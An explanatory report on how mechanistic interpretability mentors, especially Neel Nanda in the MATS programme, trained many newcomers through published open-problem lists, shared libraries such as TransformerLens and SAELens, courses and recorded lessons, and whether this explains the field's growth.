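# How mentors in mechanistic interpretability supervised many new researchers at once, and whether this explains the field's growth

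## Mechanistic interpretability and the MATS programme

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure a trained neural network uses to get from input to answer. They examine the network's internal numbers, change some of them and observe the effect on the output. Engineers don't write this procedure. It develops during training, which adjusts the network over a great many examples until its outputs are good. The field grew from a handful of people around 2021 to hundreds five years later. Many of them entered through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with senior mentors for about three months. Its best documented mentor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 people there.

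A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change with the input. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it and alter any part of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations, which are hard to read one by one, as a combination of a few features that are easier to interpret.

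### Induction heads

In The Inside View's 2023 podcast interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda calls the field's founding assumption a "bold hypothesis". Most machine learning researchers treated networks as black boxes. Interpretability researchers bet that training finds real algorithms, and that a person can often follow the algorithms that fit most naturally into a network's arithmetic.

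Induction heads are one of the findings that support the bet. A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. After "Neel", the word "Nanda" is normally a poor guess, but it is a very good one if "Neel Nanda" has already occurred five times in the text, and language models do predict it then. The natural method is to find the earlier "Neel", check what followed it, and predict the same word.

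Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, make this harder than it sounds. A transformer moves information between positions in the text through components called attention heads. For each position, a head computes a query (what information this position could use), a key (a label for the information it can provide) and a value (the information itself). The head compares the query at the current position with the key at every earlier one and copies the values from the positions that match best. But it compares the keys one at a time, and nothing in the comparison marks two positions as neighbours. The position that holds "Nanda" therefore lacks the label the search needs, one showing that the previous word was "Neel".

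Two heads in sequence solve the problem. The first copies each token's identity to the next position. The second, the induction head, can then match the latest "Neel" with the earlier position that was preceded by "Neel". That position holds "Nanda", so the head raises the probability of "Nanda" as the next word. The mechanism doesn't depend on names or meaning, since models also continue repeated strings of random tokens, which resemble almost nothing in their training data.

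Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first found induction heads in a toy model with two layers and only attention components, and later in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda told the interviewer that he had since seen them in Chinchilla, an unreleased DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, though this rests on his word rather than a published experiment. Even without the Chinchilla result, a discovery from a model small enough to study with little computing power had carried over to very large ones, which made it plausible that a beginner without a laboratory's resources could find something important.

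### From Olah's team to Nanda's

The approach goes back to Chris Olah, who led work at OpenAI on what he and his collaborators called circuits. They studied networks that classify images and traced small groups of connected neurons whose joint operation a person could explain, such as detectors for wheels and windows that feed into a detector for cars. Olah then co-founded Anthropic and led its first interpretability team, which applied the same method to language models. In late 2021 and early 2022, the team published the two papers that introduced induction heads.

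Nanda was on Olah's team at Anthropic. He had finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in about 2020 and nearly gone into finance, then spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where by his own account none of the work felt right for him. He took the job with Olah despite worrying that the work would be narrow and tedious. For the first of the two papers, he coined some of the terms for how one attention head feeds another. He settled on the field after leaving Anthropic, when he was working independently and got the first result he felt he had led himself. He analysed a small network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them with trigonometric identities.

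DeepMind hired Nanda as an individual researcher. A few months later the head of its interpretability team stepped down and Nanda took over, "by accident", as he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He was 26 at the time of the interview and had no doctorate. He put most of his rise down to luck and timing, because someone who joins a tiny, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced members for reasons that have little to do with ability. Such a field therefore also has hardly any senior people to teach newcomers. Nanda advises people who want a mentor to write to somebody junior, such as a person who joined his team in the past six months, because that person has time to answer and knows enough to help.

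Newcomers to the field also needed little access to companies' private models and computing power. Nanda told The Inside View that such access matters much less for interpretability than for scalable oversight, the search for ways to give reliable feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors. He preferred to do most of his research on openly available models anyway.

Nanda has grown more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, according to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's description of his group. He now favours "pragmatic" work that starts from a safety problem, such as detecting deception, and uses whatever method suits it, including simply reading a model's written reasoning. His 2026 scholars worked on a different kind of problem from his 2022 scholars.

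### How MATS works

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, began in late 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and is now an independent non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its participants, formerly called scholars and now called fellows, are grouped into streams. Each stream has one mentor, or several who share a research agenda, and the fellows they have chosen. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, applicants first choose among broad tracks, which range from empirical research to biosecurity, and those who advance then apply to particular streams. Mentors can set their own questions and tests. Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-executive director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that about 7% of applicants who reached the stream stage of a recent round got in.

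The main part, the research phase, is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Scholars carry out a project, usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. They can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. A research manager employed by MATS also meets most of them weekly to discuss progress and obstacles, and keeps the mentor informed. About three-quarters of scholars then take up an optional extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time scholars spend in the programme, so the usual description of MATS as a three-month course understates its length.

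At first, the programme also had a preparatory phase for everyone. SERI (2022), the Stanford initiative's announcement of the second round, described four weeks of part-time reading, then a two-week "research sprint" to test whether scholar and mentor suited each other, followed by eight weeks in Berkeley. By the winter of 2023–24, MATS had replaced the common training phase with discussion groups, but Nanda kept one for his own stream. It lasted about a month, took place online and ended in a sprint, and he chose his scholars mainly by how they did in it.

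MATS does not employ its scholars. Kidd describes them as independent researchers who live on grants from a third party, while the programme supplies housing, offices and mentoring. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, rising to $7,680 in the extension, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. The size of the stipend affects how many people can take part. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues on the programme's staff, reports that MATS cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour after alumni said they would have come for less, and that the saving paid for about 18 more scholars in a cohort of 63.

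### Why a mentor usually takes only a few people

Money limits the programme's size, but the limit MATS has stressed from the start is its mentors' time. SERI called it "our limiting constraint" in 2022 and argued that working one-to-one with a mentor is the fastest way to learn alignment theory research, and better for many people than reading alone. The organisers therefore preferred turning away a strong applicant to letting a weak one take up a mentor's time.

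Scholars in the winter of 2023–24 reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. At the median rate, ten scholars with separate projects would take up half of a 40-hour week, and most mentors also have their own research to do. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors about this, 95% said that one more scholar would have meant less progress on their own projects. Mentors therefore capped the number of scholars they took. Within those caps, MATS allocated places by the expected benefit of each additional scholar, reasoning that a first scholar for a new mentor could be worth more than an eighth for an experienced one.

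There were roughly three scholars per mentor (the retrospective gives 20 mentors in one place and 23 in another). For the summer of 2026, MATS planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors, close to one to one, although some of those mentors supervise jointly. Nanda took ten people into the research phase in the winter of 2023–24, almost a sixth of the cohort.

The limit may be less firm than MATS's wording suggests. That same winter, MATS lacked the money to fund as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so at least some mentors had room for more. Kidd estimates that applications to mentor are growing by about half each year, which suggests that many people are willing to mentor but too few meet MATS's standard. In late 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls, but the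 interviews gave no figure for how many. MATS describes the interviews as a collection of impressions, and it has some interest in the finding because it exists to relieve a shortage of trained researchers.

Individual scholars' accounts give a better idea of thin supervision. One scholar from the winter of 2023–24 wrote that the mentor had known the project only at a high level. The scholar enjoyed the freedom and found the mentor encouraging, but would have liked more involvement, and got much of the missing help from another scholar and the research manager. Whether this is a failure of mentoring or a form of it that takes less of a mentor's time depends on what such scholars go on to produce.

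### Two explanations of the growth

Mechanistic interpretability took up a large share of MATS in those years. It featured in 37% of scholars' talks at the end of the winter 2023–24 round, which was more than the organisers wanted, and they planned to reduce its share in the next round. Newcomers were keen on the subject, and Nanda accepted several times as many scholars into his stream as mentors usually did.

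The field may have grown because of how mentors like Nanda worked. They published lists of problems, built shared tools, chose people by trial research, kept projects short and supervised lightly, so one experienced person could train many others. Another possible explanation is that interpretability questions happen to divide into parts that different people can finish independently, so many beginners could make progress under almost any competent mentor. If the mentoring made the difference, mentors who adopt Nanda's methods should also produce many capable researchers in other parts of AI safety, and interpretability mentors who work in the ordinary way should produce few. If the problems made the difference, interpretability should have grown quickly under mentors of every style, and Nanda's methods should work much less well on an agenda whose steps have to be done in order.

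## Published lists of open problems

Newcomers need a research question that is still open, small enough to finish and answerable with existing methods. Beginners can't easily judge this, so a mentor usually has to find a question for each new person, and gives them all much the same advice on where to start and what to avoid. If the mentor publishes the questions and advice, any number of people can start without a meeting, and the mentor can keep meetings for those who already have results to discuss.

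Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022. It has a guide to getting started, an introduction and nine posts, each on one category of problem. He wrote it for people new to the field. He wanted them to understand transformers first, ideally by programming one, but he thought the field already had enough methods and worked examples for them to make progress with little other background.

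A reader called Kunvar turned the list into a searchable table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has 339 rows, more than the list's title suggests. Each row has a grade from A (easiest) to D (hardest).

| Category | Problems | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Models trained on algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
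| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Changes during training | 38 | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Techniques, tools and automation | 59 | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Features in language models | 63 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 339 | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 |

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Many of the easiest problems are in the last category, where a beginner can start by reading the texts that most strongly activate a given neuron. Nanda had already collected these texts on a website called Neuroscope.

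### From a question to a first experiment

One A-grade problem extends a result from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its researchers had studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 100 million parameters, completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a bottle of milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary". In this task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), the model detects the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and predicts the other name. Redwood traced this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

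The problem reads: "Understand IOI in the Stanford mistral models. Does the same circuit arise?" Stanford researchers trained these replications of GPT-2 Small from five different random starting points. The question has a yes-or-no answer, and a newcomer can compare their results with the circuit Redwood published for GPT-2 Small. Nanda added that people could copy Redwood's code almost unchanged, and models of this size run on a free online notebook. Either answer would be useful. If the circuit differs between copies of the same model, researchers should be careful about generalising from any single one.

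"How does addition work?" has a C. Nanda suggested two-digit sums and named two models large enough to be worth studying: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, which gets about 15% of them right, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, which gets about 50%. He also offered a hypothesis from his own work on modular addition. If the large models also treat numbers as rotations, their activations should contain directions that correspond to

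cos((a + b + x)ω) and sin((a + b + x)ω), with ω = 2πk/100,

where a and b are the two inputs, x is a possible carry from another position and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. When the sum grows by 100, the angle makes k full turns and ends where it began. This gives a newcomer something definite to look for. But the work is still much harder than the IOI problem, because the larger of the two models probably needs several graphics processors or one very powerful one, and both may split numbers into tokens inconsistently. Some hard problems come with much less help. For the question of how models learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, Nanda's advice was little more than to pick a specific task that GPT-J or GPT-NeoX can do.

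Nanda's general advice resembles what a mentor might say in the first few weeks. He recommended studying behaviours that follow a simple rule, occur often in the training data and come down to a choice between two single-word answers. He advised people to start by feeding the model many variations of the input, then form hypotheses about its method and look for experiments that could prove them wrong. He also advised using quick, unreliable techniques before slow, rigorous ones, and choosing the smallest model that can do the task. He warned that beginners often invent complicated explanations for simple phenomena, and he described particular traps, such as misreading the effect of removing GPT-2 Small's first layer of neurons. The model performs terribly at everything without that layer, so a newcomer who finds that removing it ruins one task has probably learned nothing about the task.

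Nanda listed a problem about backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally do a job. Arthur Conmy was already working on it, and Nanda gave readers Conmy's contact details, so they could ask him questions.

A mentor still has to look at each researcher's graphs and notice when they don't support the conclusion, because nobody can write that feedback in advance. Nanda told readers to search regularly for flaws in their own work, but he was writing for beginners, who are the most likely to miss them. With a list, mentors can skip the first conversations about a project, but they still need to have the later ones about results.

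Most of the problems don't depend on each other. Only 24 of the 339 rows begin with "Using" and the number of another row, which means that someone has to do the other problem first. Hundreds of people could in principle have worked on the list at once. This supports the view that interpretability was unusually easy to divide, but less strongly than it seems to, because Nanda chose problems that newcomers could start on. Questions that need a long series of steps were less likely to make the list, however important they were.

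### Keeping track of who is working on what

Jay Bailey, another reader, wanted to see all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty. He made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which has one column for finished work and another for people who are working on a problem or would like to. Readers propose entries as comments for the spreadsheet's editor to approve. Kunvar's table added filters and a column for requesting collaborators or mentors. Both trackers include a request to date entries, so that others can tell how recently someone expressed interest.

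People could also use these tables, instead of asking a mentor, to find out who else was interested in their question, but neither was complete. In July 2023, someone claimed a problem about how GPT-2 Small predicts three-letter acronyms, which appears as claimed in Bailey's spreadsheet but not in Kunvar's table. Another person's claim that month, on a problem about backup heads, appears only in Kunvar's table. Anyone who checked just one of the two could have duplicated someone else's work.

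Sign-ups for problems are also poor evidence of activity. Only 12 rows in Kunvar's table have a dated note from somebody working on the problem, and Kunvar wrote five of those notes. Seven of the first 91 problems in Bailey's spreadsheet have a person's name beside them but no result.

### How much of the list people completed

On 20 July 2023, about seven months after Nanda began the series, the trackers showed existing work on 12 problems, according to the description of the prediction market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). The few people who bet on the market, with play money, predicted that 23% of the list, or about 78 of the 339 rows, would have existing work dating from before January 2025.

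By September 2025, Bailey's spreadsheet linked to work on about 16 of its first 91 problems. These included seven of the 12 problems graded A (the easiest grade), seven of the 44 graded B and two of the 18 graded C. Of the other 17 problems, two were graded D and the rest had mixed grades, such as B–C. Nanda's grades therefore seem to have been a reasonable guide to what newcomers could finish.

About five of the 16 link to research papers. The others link to notebooks, code, blog posts, shared documents, a hackathon entry and what looks like a university course project. Some of the links don't lead to an answer to the question beside them. For example, the row on addition in large models includes two posts about a toy model trained on subtraction. Its write-up on addition is also listed under a separate problem about training a model to add five-digit numbers. Another row lists a paper only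 as one that "may tackle" the problem.

The count also misses work that nobody reported, such as a solution by someone who didn't know about the tracker. It leaves out people who tried a problem, learned the methods and moved on to a different question, although that would be a good outcome for a list meant to help people into the field. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with its own interpretability team, wrote in 2024 that lists such as Nanda's had been very useful to people entering the field. That is better evidence of the list's value as training than the number of completed rows, but it is one team's impression. Weaker evidence comes from an early 2023 comment on *What's the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The commenter recommended the list for its specific problems and detailed guidance, but admitted to not having looked at it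 closely.

Of the listed problems, the one with the clearest path to a paper is how models continue common sequences, such as "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday". In rushed preliminary work at a hackathon, one person found components that the model used for several kinds of sequence, including an attention head that produced the next member. Bailey's spreadsheet also links to a post on how GPT-2 Small handles time, and to a December 2023 paper that continued the post's research on such heads. The paper addresses the listed question, but nothing in the spreadsheet shows that the paper's question came from Nanda.

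One finished project went further than its A-grade problem required. Someone trained a small model to find the largest number in a list and worked out how the model did it. By July 2023, there was also an attempt to formalise this analysis in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

One entry came from someone taking a course from BlueDot, which runs introductory classes in AI safety, and others came from people at hackathons. At least some of them probably started without any supervision from Nanda. If so, publishing a list widened the field beyond the people he could mentor, and other mentors could send their own scholars to it. The list is hard to assign to either explanation of the field's growth, because writing it took an experienced mentor's judgement and its success depended on there being so many small problems to write down.

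### How quickly lists age

Apollo Research published a list in 2024 because its interpretability team had more ideas than it could pursue. The team also thought that many of the problems on Nanda's list, then a little over a year and a half old, were no longer at the frontier of the field. None of the 339 rows in Kunvar's table of Nanda's problems mentions sparse autoencoders, while most of Apollo's ideas concern them or transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

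One of Apollo's ideas is to check whether SAEs learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions. SAE features can't have negative activations, so if a language model uses both the positive and negative sides of a direction, the SAE needs two features to represent it, and a researcher who counts features will count that direction twice. A newcomer could start on this fairly quickly. Other ideas are much vaguer, such as working out what it would mean for a feature to be spread across several layers. Apollo didn't grade its ideas by difficulty, so beginners have to judge that for themselves or ask. The team named the person who proposed each idea and invited people to get in touch, which makes the list easier to write but takes more of the researchers' time afterwards.

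The new topic soon became dated as well. In his summary of a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin described SAEs as the field's biggest bet and wrote that they had not lived up to initial expectations. Nanda also abandoned the aim of much of his 2022 list, to reverse-engineer models completely, when he turned to pragmatic work, a change he explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A mentor who relies on a published list therefore has to rewrite it every year or two, or newcomers will spend their first months on questions that experienced researchers no longer pursue.

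*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which shares its title with Kunvar's table, uses "open problem" to mean something much larger. Its 29 authors, including Nanda and Conmy, reviewed the field's priorities for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, covering methods, applications, and related social and political questions. One of the problems is that researchers have no solid theory of how to divide a network into parts, which nobody could settle in a first project. The review has no difficulty grades or starter code. It can help an established researcher or a funder decide what matters, but a newcomer would still need someone to turn one of its problems into an experiment.

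The easiest problems have lasted better, though mostly as exercises. In *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, McDougall (2023) asked readers to work out how small trained models performed tasks such as addition and sorting, which had both been open problems on Nanda's list. His challenges inspired Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that was running in 2026, in which each trained model comes with a starter notebook. One puzzle is to work out how a model finds the largest number in a list, which is much like the problem that led to the work in Coq. Such puzzles stay useful as research advances because beginners can practise on them without producing anything new.

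### Whose interests the lists reflect

A list written by one person can narrow a field if hundreds of newcomers adopt that person's interests. Nanda's list includes things about models that confuse him, extensions of his research on modular addition, and many problems that rely on models he trained or on his tool Neuroscope. In 2023 he told an audience that OpenAI had released a better tool, but the problems built around Neuroscope stayed on the list.

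However, newcomers don't seem to have followed Nanda's enthusiasm very closely. He wrote that he was less excited about algorithmic tasks in general than about some other categories, though he thought they were good practice. Ten of the first 30 problems in that category had linked work by September 2025. He said he would love to see people study one-layer language models, yet none of the 23 problems on toy language models had any linked work. The algorithmic category is easier to start because it opens with beginner problems, such as sorting a list of four numbers, where a newcomer can train a model and knows exactly what it should output. None of the toy language model problems has a plain A in Bailey's spreadsheet. A mentor who wants newcomers to work on something harder may need to break it into equally clear first steps or assign it to them directly.

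## Shared software and teaching materials

A newcomer who has picked a question from Nanda's list still needs software that gives access to a model's internal activations. Ordinary software for language models takes in text and returns a prediction, and it normally discards the activations computed in between. In 2022, people outside the AI companies often had to write the missing code themselves and learn the techniques from scattered papers. Researchers have since published libraries, trained networks, courses and recordings that save newcomers much of this work and save mentors from repeating the same explanations.

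### Hooks and TransformerLens

PyTorch, the programming library behind most of these models, provides basic access to activations through hooks. A hook is a small function that a researcher attaches to a chosen point in the network. When the computation reaches that point, PyTorch passes the activations there to the function, which can save a copy or return different values for the network to use instead. A newcomer working only with hooks has to find the right points in the code, which differs from model to model, and keep track of everything they have attached and saved.

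*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that Anthropic built for its own staff. It lets researchers working in a notebook attach hooks to useful, named points in a model, even if the model is too large for one computer. The interpretability team used it for nearly all its work. It also shortened the "time to first plot", because a server could keep a popular model loaded between experiments.

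After Nanda left Anthropic, he found the public alternatives so frustrating that he wrote his own library, TransformerLens. He based its main features on Garcon and wanted it to help people enter the field without a company's infrastructure. The code repository dates from August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, so newcomers had the library about four months before the list of problems. One line of code loads a model such as GPT-2 Small, and another runs it on a sentence and keeps the activations. Each activation has a name that gives its layer and component. The names follow the same pattern in every supported model, so a newcomer can often reuse an experiment on a second model with few changes.

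The library's documentation lists eight pieces of research that used it. Nanda is an author of five. The other three, including Conmy's method for finding circuits automatically, came from people working without him. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote in a comment on Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, a 2025 appeal for money to maintain the library, that more than 500 public code repositories relied on it. Some belonged to Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Ali was urging people to donate, and the figure doesn't distinguish major projects from abandoned coursework, but it is far more than one mentor's scholars could account for.

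This makes it harder to separate the two explanations of the field's growth. Nanda wrote the library, so it is part of how he helped newcomers. But scholars of every other interpretability mentor can use it too, so it would have helped the field grow whatever the mentors' style, just as easily divided problems would have. And one library could serve so many projects only because most need the same two operations, reading activations and changing them.

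Not everyone who needed TransformerLens used it. In a May 2023 post, *nice hooks*, boristhebrave (2023) described joining an interpretability hackathon, noticing "how bad the tooling is in this area" and writing a new library for hooks. TransformerLens was already eight months old, but the blogger may not have known about it or may have wanted something simpler.

### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a single activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes.

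In the task with John and Mary, for example, the clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts have the same number of tokens, and their positions match one to one. The experiment has four steps.

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. Record the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
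2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the same difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with a hook that replaces the output of one attention head with its saved output from the clean run. Record the difference once more.
4. Calculate the effect of that head:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after patching. The effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so this head's output alone restores three-quarters of the gap between the two prompts. If patching another head gives −2.7, its effect is 0.05, and the researcher can probably ignore it. A result of −3.6 gives an effect of −0.1, so the head pushes the model away from the right answer.

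GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so a newcomer can test them all with 144 short runs and plot the effects as a grid. TransformerLens reduces this to a few lines of code, but the newcomer still has to interpret the grid. The effects needn't add up to 1, because later heads respond to the output of earlier heads. The choice of prompts also limits what the experiment can detect. A head that only detects that names are present does much the same thing in both runs, so it scores about 0 even if the model can't do the task without it.

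Callum McDougall, who set the monthly puzzles, teaches this technique in ARENA, a course of programming exercises. In its interpretability chapter, students write GPT-2 from scratch and then learn TransformerLens by looking for induction heads. Later they reproduce Redwood's analysis of the John and Mary task, including the patching. The exercises come with solutions, so students can check their work without a teacher. McDougall wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". Nanda now sends newcomers to particular parts of the course instead of explaining these basics himself. He considers the material on transformers, tools and patching the most important, and tells them to skim or skip the part on training SAEs.

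### A happiness vector

Nanda also sets newcomers an exercise in changing a model's behaviour. The newcomers first ask a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. They then run a small model, such as GPT-2 Small, on all 64 prompts and save its activations at a middle layer.

The activations they save come from the residual stream, a running total that a transformer keeps at each position in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024) explains that each attention and feed-forward block adds a vector (a list of numbers) to this total, and that the model calculates its prediction from the final value. A researcher can therefore add a vector too, and later blocks will process it along with the rest of the total.

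The newcomer calculates the steering vector v and adds it while the model is writing:

v = (mean activation on happy prompts) − (mean activation on sad prompts)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, h′ is its new value and α sets the strength of the change. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers at each position, but this invented example uses three. If the happy mean is (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the sad mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), then v is (1.5, 0, −1.2). The second number in v is 0 because both means have the same value there. With α = 2, the newcomer adds (3, 0, −2.4) to the residual stream.

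Another language model then rates how happy the resulting text is, and the rating should go up. Nanda recommends leaving out each prompt's first token when calculating the means, because its activations are often abnormally large. He also recommends trying many values of α, since the effect depends heavily on it.

The exercise takes a newcomer through most of a small experiment: making data, reading activations, changing them and measuring the result. But if the happy prompts contain more exclamation marks than the sad ones, v will partly represent punctuation, and no library would flag the problem. Someone who has only followed the instructions may not think of this, but an experienced mentor who reads a few of the prompts probably would.

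### Trained autoencoders and larger models

Other projects need a trained SAE, which a newcomer can't easily make. Training one means collecting activations over a large amount of text, and someone then has to work out what each feature responds to. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) provides code for training SAEs and for loading ones trained by others, with tutorials that run in an online notebook. Some of this code was originally in TransformerLens, until its maintainers moved it out with version 2.0.

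Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, which Nanda leads, has released large collections of trained SAEs under the name Gemma Scope. The first collection, from 2024, was for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight Google models. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3. Because a company with plenty of computing power has already trained these networks, a student can start by studying what the features do.

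Neuronpedia, a free website, requires no installation. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes tools for searching SAE features, testing them on new text and using them to steer a model without a graphics processor. The site also covers 8.6 million ordinary neurons in 10 models, with explanations from volunteers, so a beginner can use it for the work that Nanda's list suggested doing with Neuroscope. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced that the site's founder had made its code public and released four terabytes of data. By 2026, the site offered more than five terabytes. These figures describe the site's contents and don't show how many people use it.

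Few newcomers have hardware that can run very large models. *Garcon* solved this problem for Anthropic's staff, and *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a public equivalent. NNsight is a library for specifying changes to a model. Researchers can run the experiment on their own computer or send it to NDIF, a remote service that keeps large open-weight models loaded and shares them among many users. In one demonstration, a researcher sets a few neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a high value, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie". The same approach works on models that no student could run at home. In 2025, Nanda pointed newcomers to a hosted Llama model with 405 billion parameters, more than 3,000 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

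Trainees have built some of these tools. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library that draws attribution graphs, diagrams that partly reveal the steps a model took to reach a particular output. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mentored by two of the company's researchers. Neuronpedia hosts the graphs. Nanda now suggests a starter project in which newcomers use such a graph to form a hypothesis about a small Gemma model, then test it by another method. By supervising two people who build a tool, a mentor can therefore also help many later newcomers.

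### Teaching by recording

Nanda's recorded lessons began with very little preparation. He told The Inside View that he got the idea from Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who had filmed himself reading an interpretability paper and playing with its interactive graphics. One evening Nanda talked through the first of Anthropic's two papers on induction heads in a call booth until three in the morning, using his laptop's microphone and drawing the diagrams on its trackpad. He remembered the three-hour video getting about 5,000 views. Several people told him that the paper had made no sense to them until they watched the video.

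He later recorded many of these walkthroughs as conversations, because he was less likely to put off a video if he had arranged to meet someone. Recording is a very efficient use of a mentor's time, since three hours is about as long as the average MATS mentor spent communicating with scholars in a week, and the next cohort can still watch the recording.

Nanda also films himself doing research. The recordings show what he tries when an experiment gives a baffling result. A paper leaves out most of that confusion and presents the experiments that worked, in an order that makes sense afterwards. Viewers can also see how fast he works. He thinks beginners should aim for a new plot every few minutes when the experiments are quick enough. Scholars would normally pick up such habits by sitting next to someone, who, unlike a video, could also respond to their own experiments.

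Nanda's written guides mainly try to stop people from preparing for too long. In an early one, Nanda and Smith argued that most people greatly overestimate the skills they need. They asked for linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, some Python and PyTorch, and a thorough understanding of transformers, which readers could test by writing and training a tiny GPT-2. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, also by Nanda, collects the jargon that newcomers would otherwise have to look up across many papers.

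By 2025, he was advising newcomers to spend at most a month, or about 200 hours of work, on the basics and then start small projects whether or not they felt ready. He warned that people with an academic background often read papers for months before writing any code. A deadline suits this subject because experiments are cheap and someone can go back to learn a missing piece of mathematics in half a day. It would work less well in a field where a mistake in the first month could waste an expensive experiment.

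### Language models as tutors and programmers

Much of Nanda's 2025 advice is about using language models, which he thought often beat novices at interpretability but struggled to beat experts. Models answer questions about a paper or library much better when the prompt includes its text or source code, so Nanda shares a folder of files for newcomers to paste in, including a default file for anyone unsure what they need. He suggests putting Ferrando and colleagues' overview in the prompt, explaining each technique to the model, and asking for corrections. Because models tend to flatter, he tells people to pretend that someone else wrote the explanation and to ask for harsh criticism.

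He advises newcomers working through ARENA to use a language model only as a tutor and never copy its code, because they are there to learn. For research, he thinks it's a mistake not to have a model write much of the code. If a model wrote the key experiments with little checking, he recommends programming them again by hand before publishing, in case a bug produced the result.

In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his MATS scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from twelve months earlier, and that better language models probably explained "a good chunk" of the difference. He gave no measurements, and stronger applicants or his growing experience as a mentor could also have contributed. His explanation still carries some weight because he had an obvious reason to credit his mentoring, but instead credited tools that every other mentor's scholars could also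 use. If he is right, year-to-year gains in his scholars' output are weak evidence that his methods improved. Language models' contribution has probably grown since, as AI agents have begun to carry out longer pieces of research.

### What shared tools cost

A good tool makes some experiments much easier than others, and newcomers tend to do the easy ones. Nanda has criticised a wave of papers, including some of his own, that made small improvements to SAEs or simply tried them on another task. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, found that most earlier work had judged progress on SAEs by indirect measures with unclear practical relevance. Its 15 authors include Lin, Bloom and David Chanin, who between them run Neuronpedia and maintain SAELens, so the people who made SAEs easy to use also saw the need for better tests.

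The tools didn't necessarily start the interest in SAEs. Neuronpedia began as a site where volunteers wrote explanations of neurons, and *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that its developers turned to SAEs to help researchers who were already studying them. The developers were following the field's interests as well as spreading them. Whether or not the tools came first, ten scholars who learn from one course and use one library are likely to propose similar projects, and their mentor has to notice when a method is in the plan only because it's easy to run.

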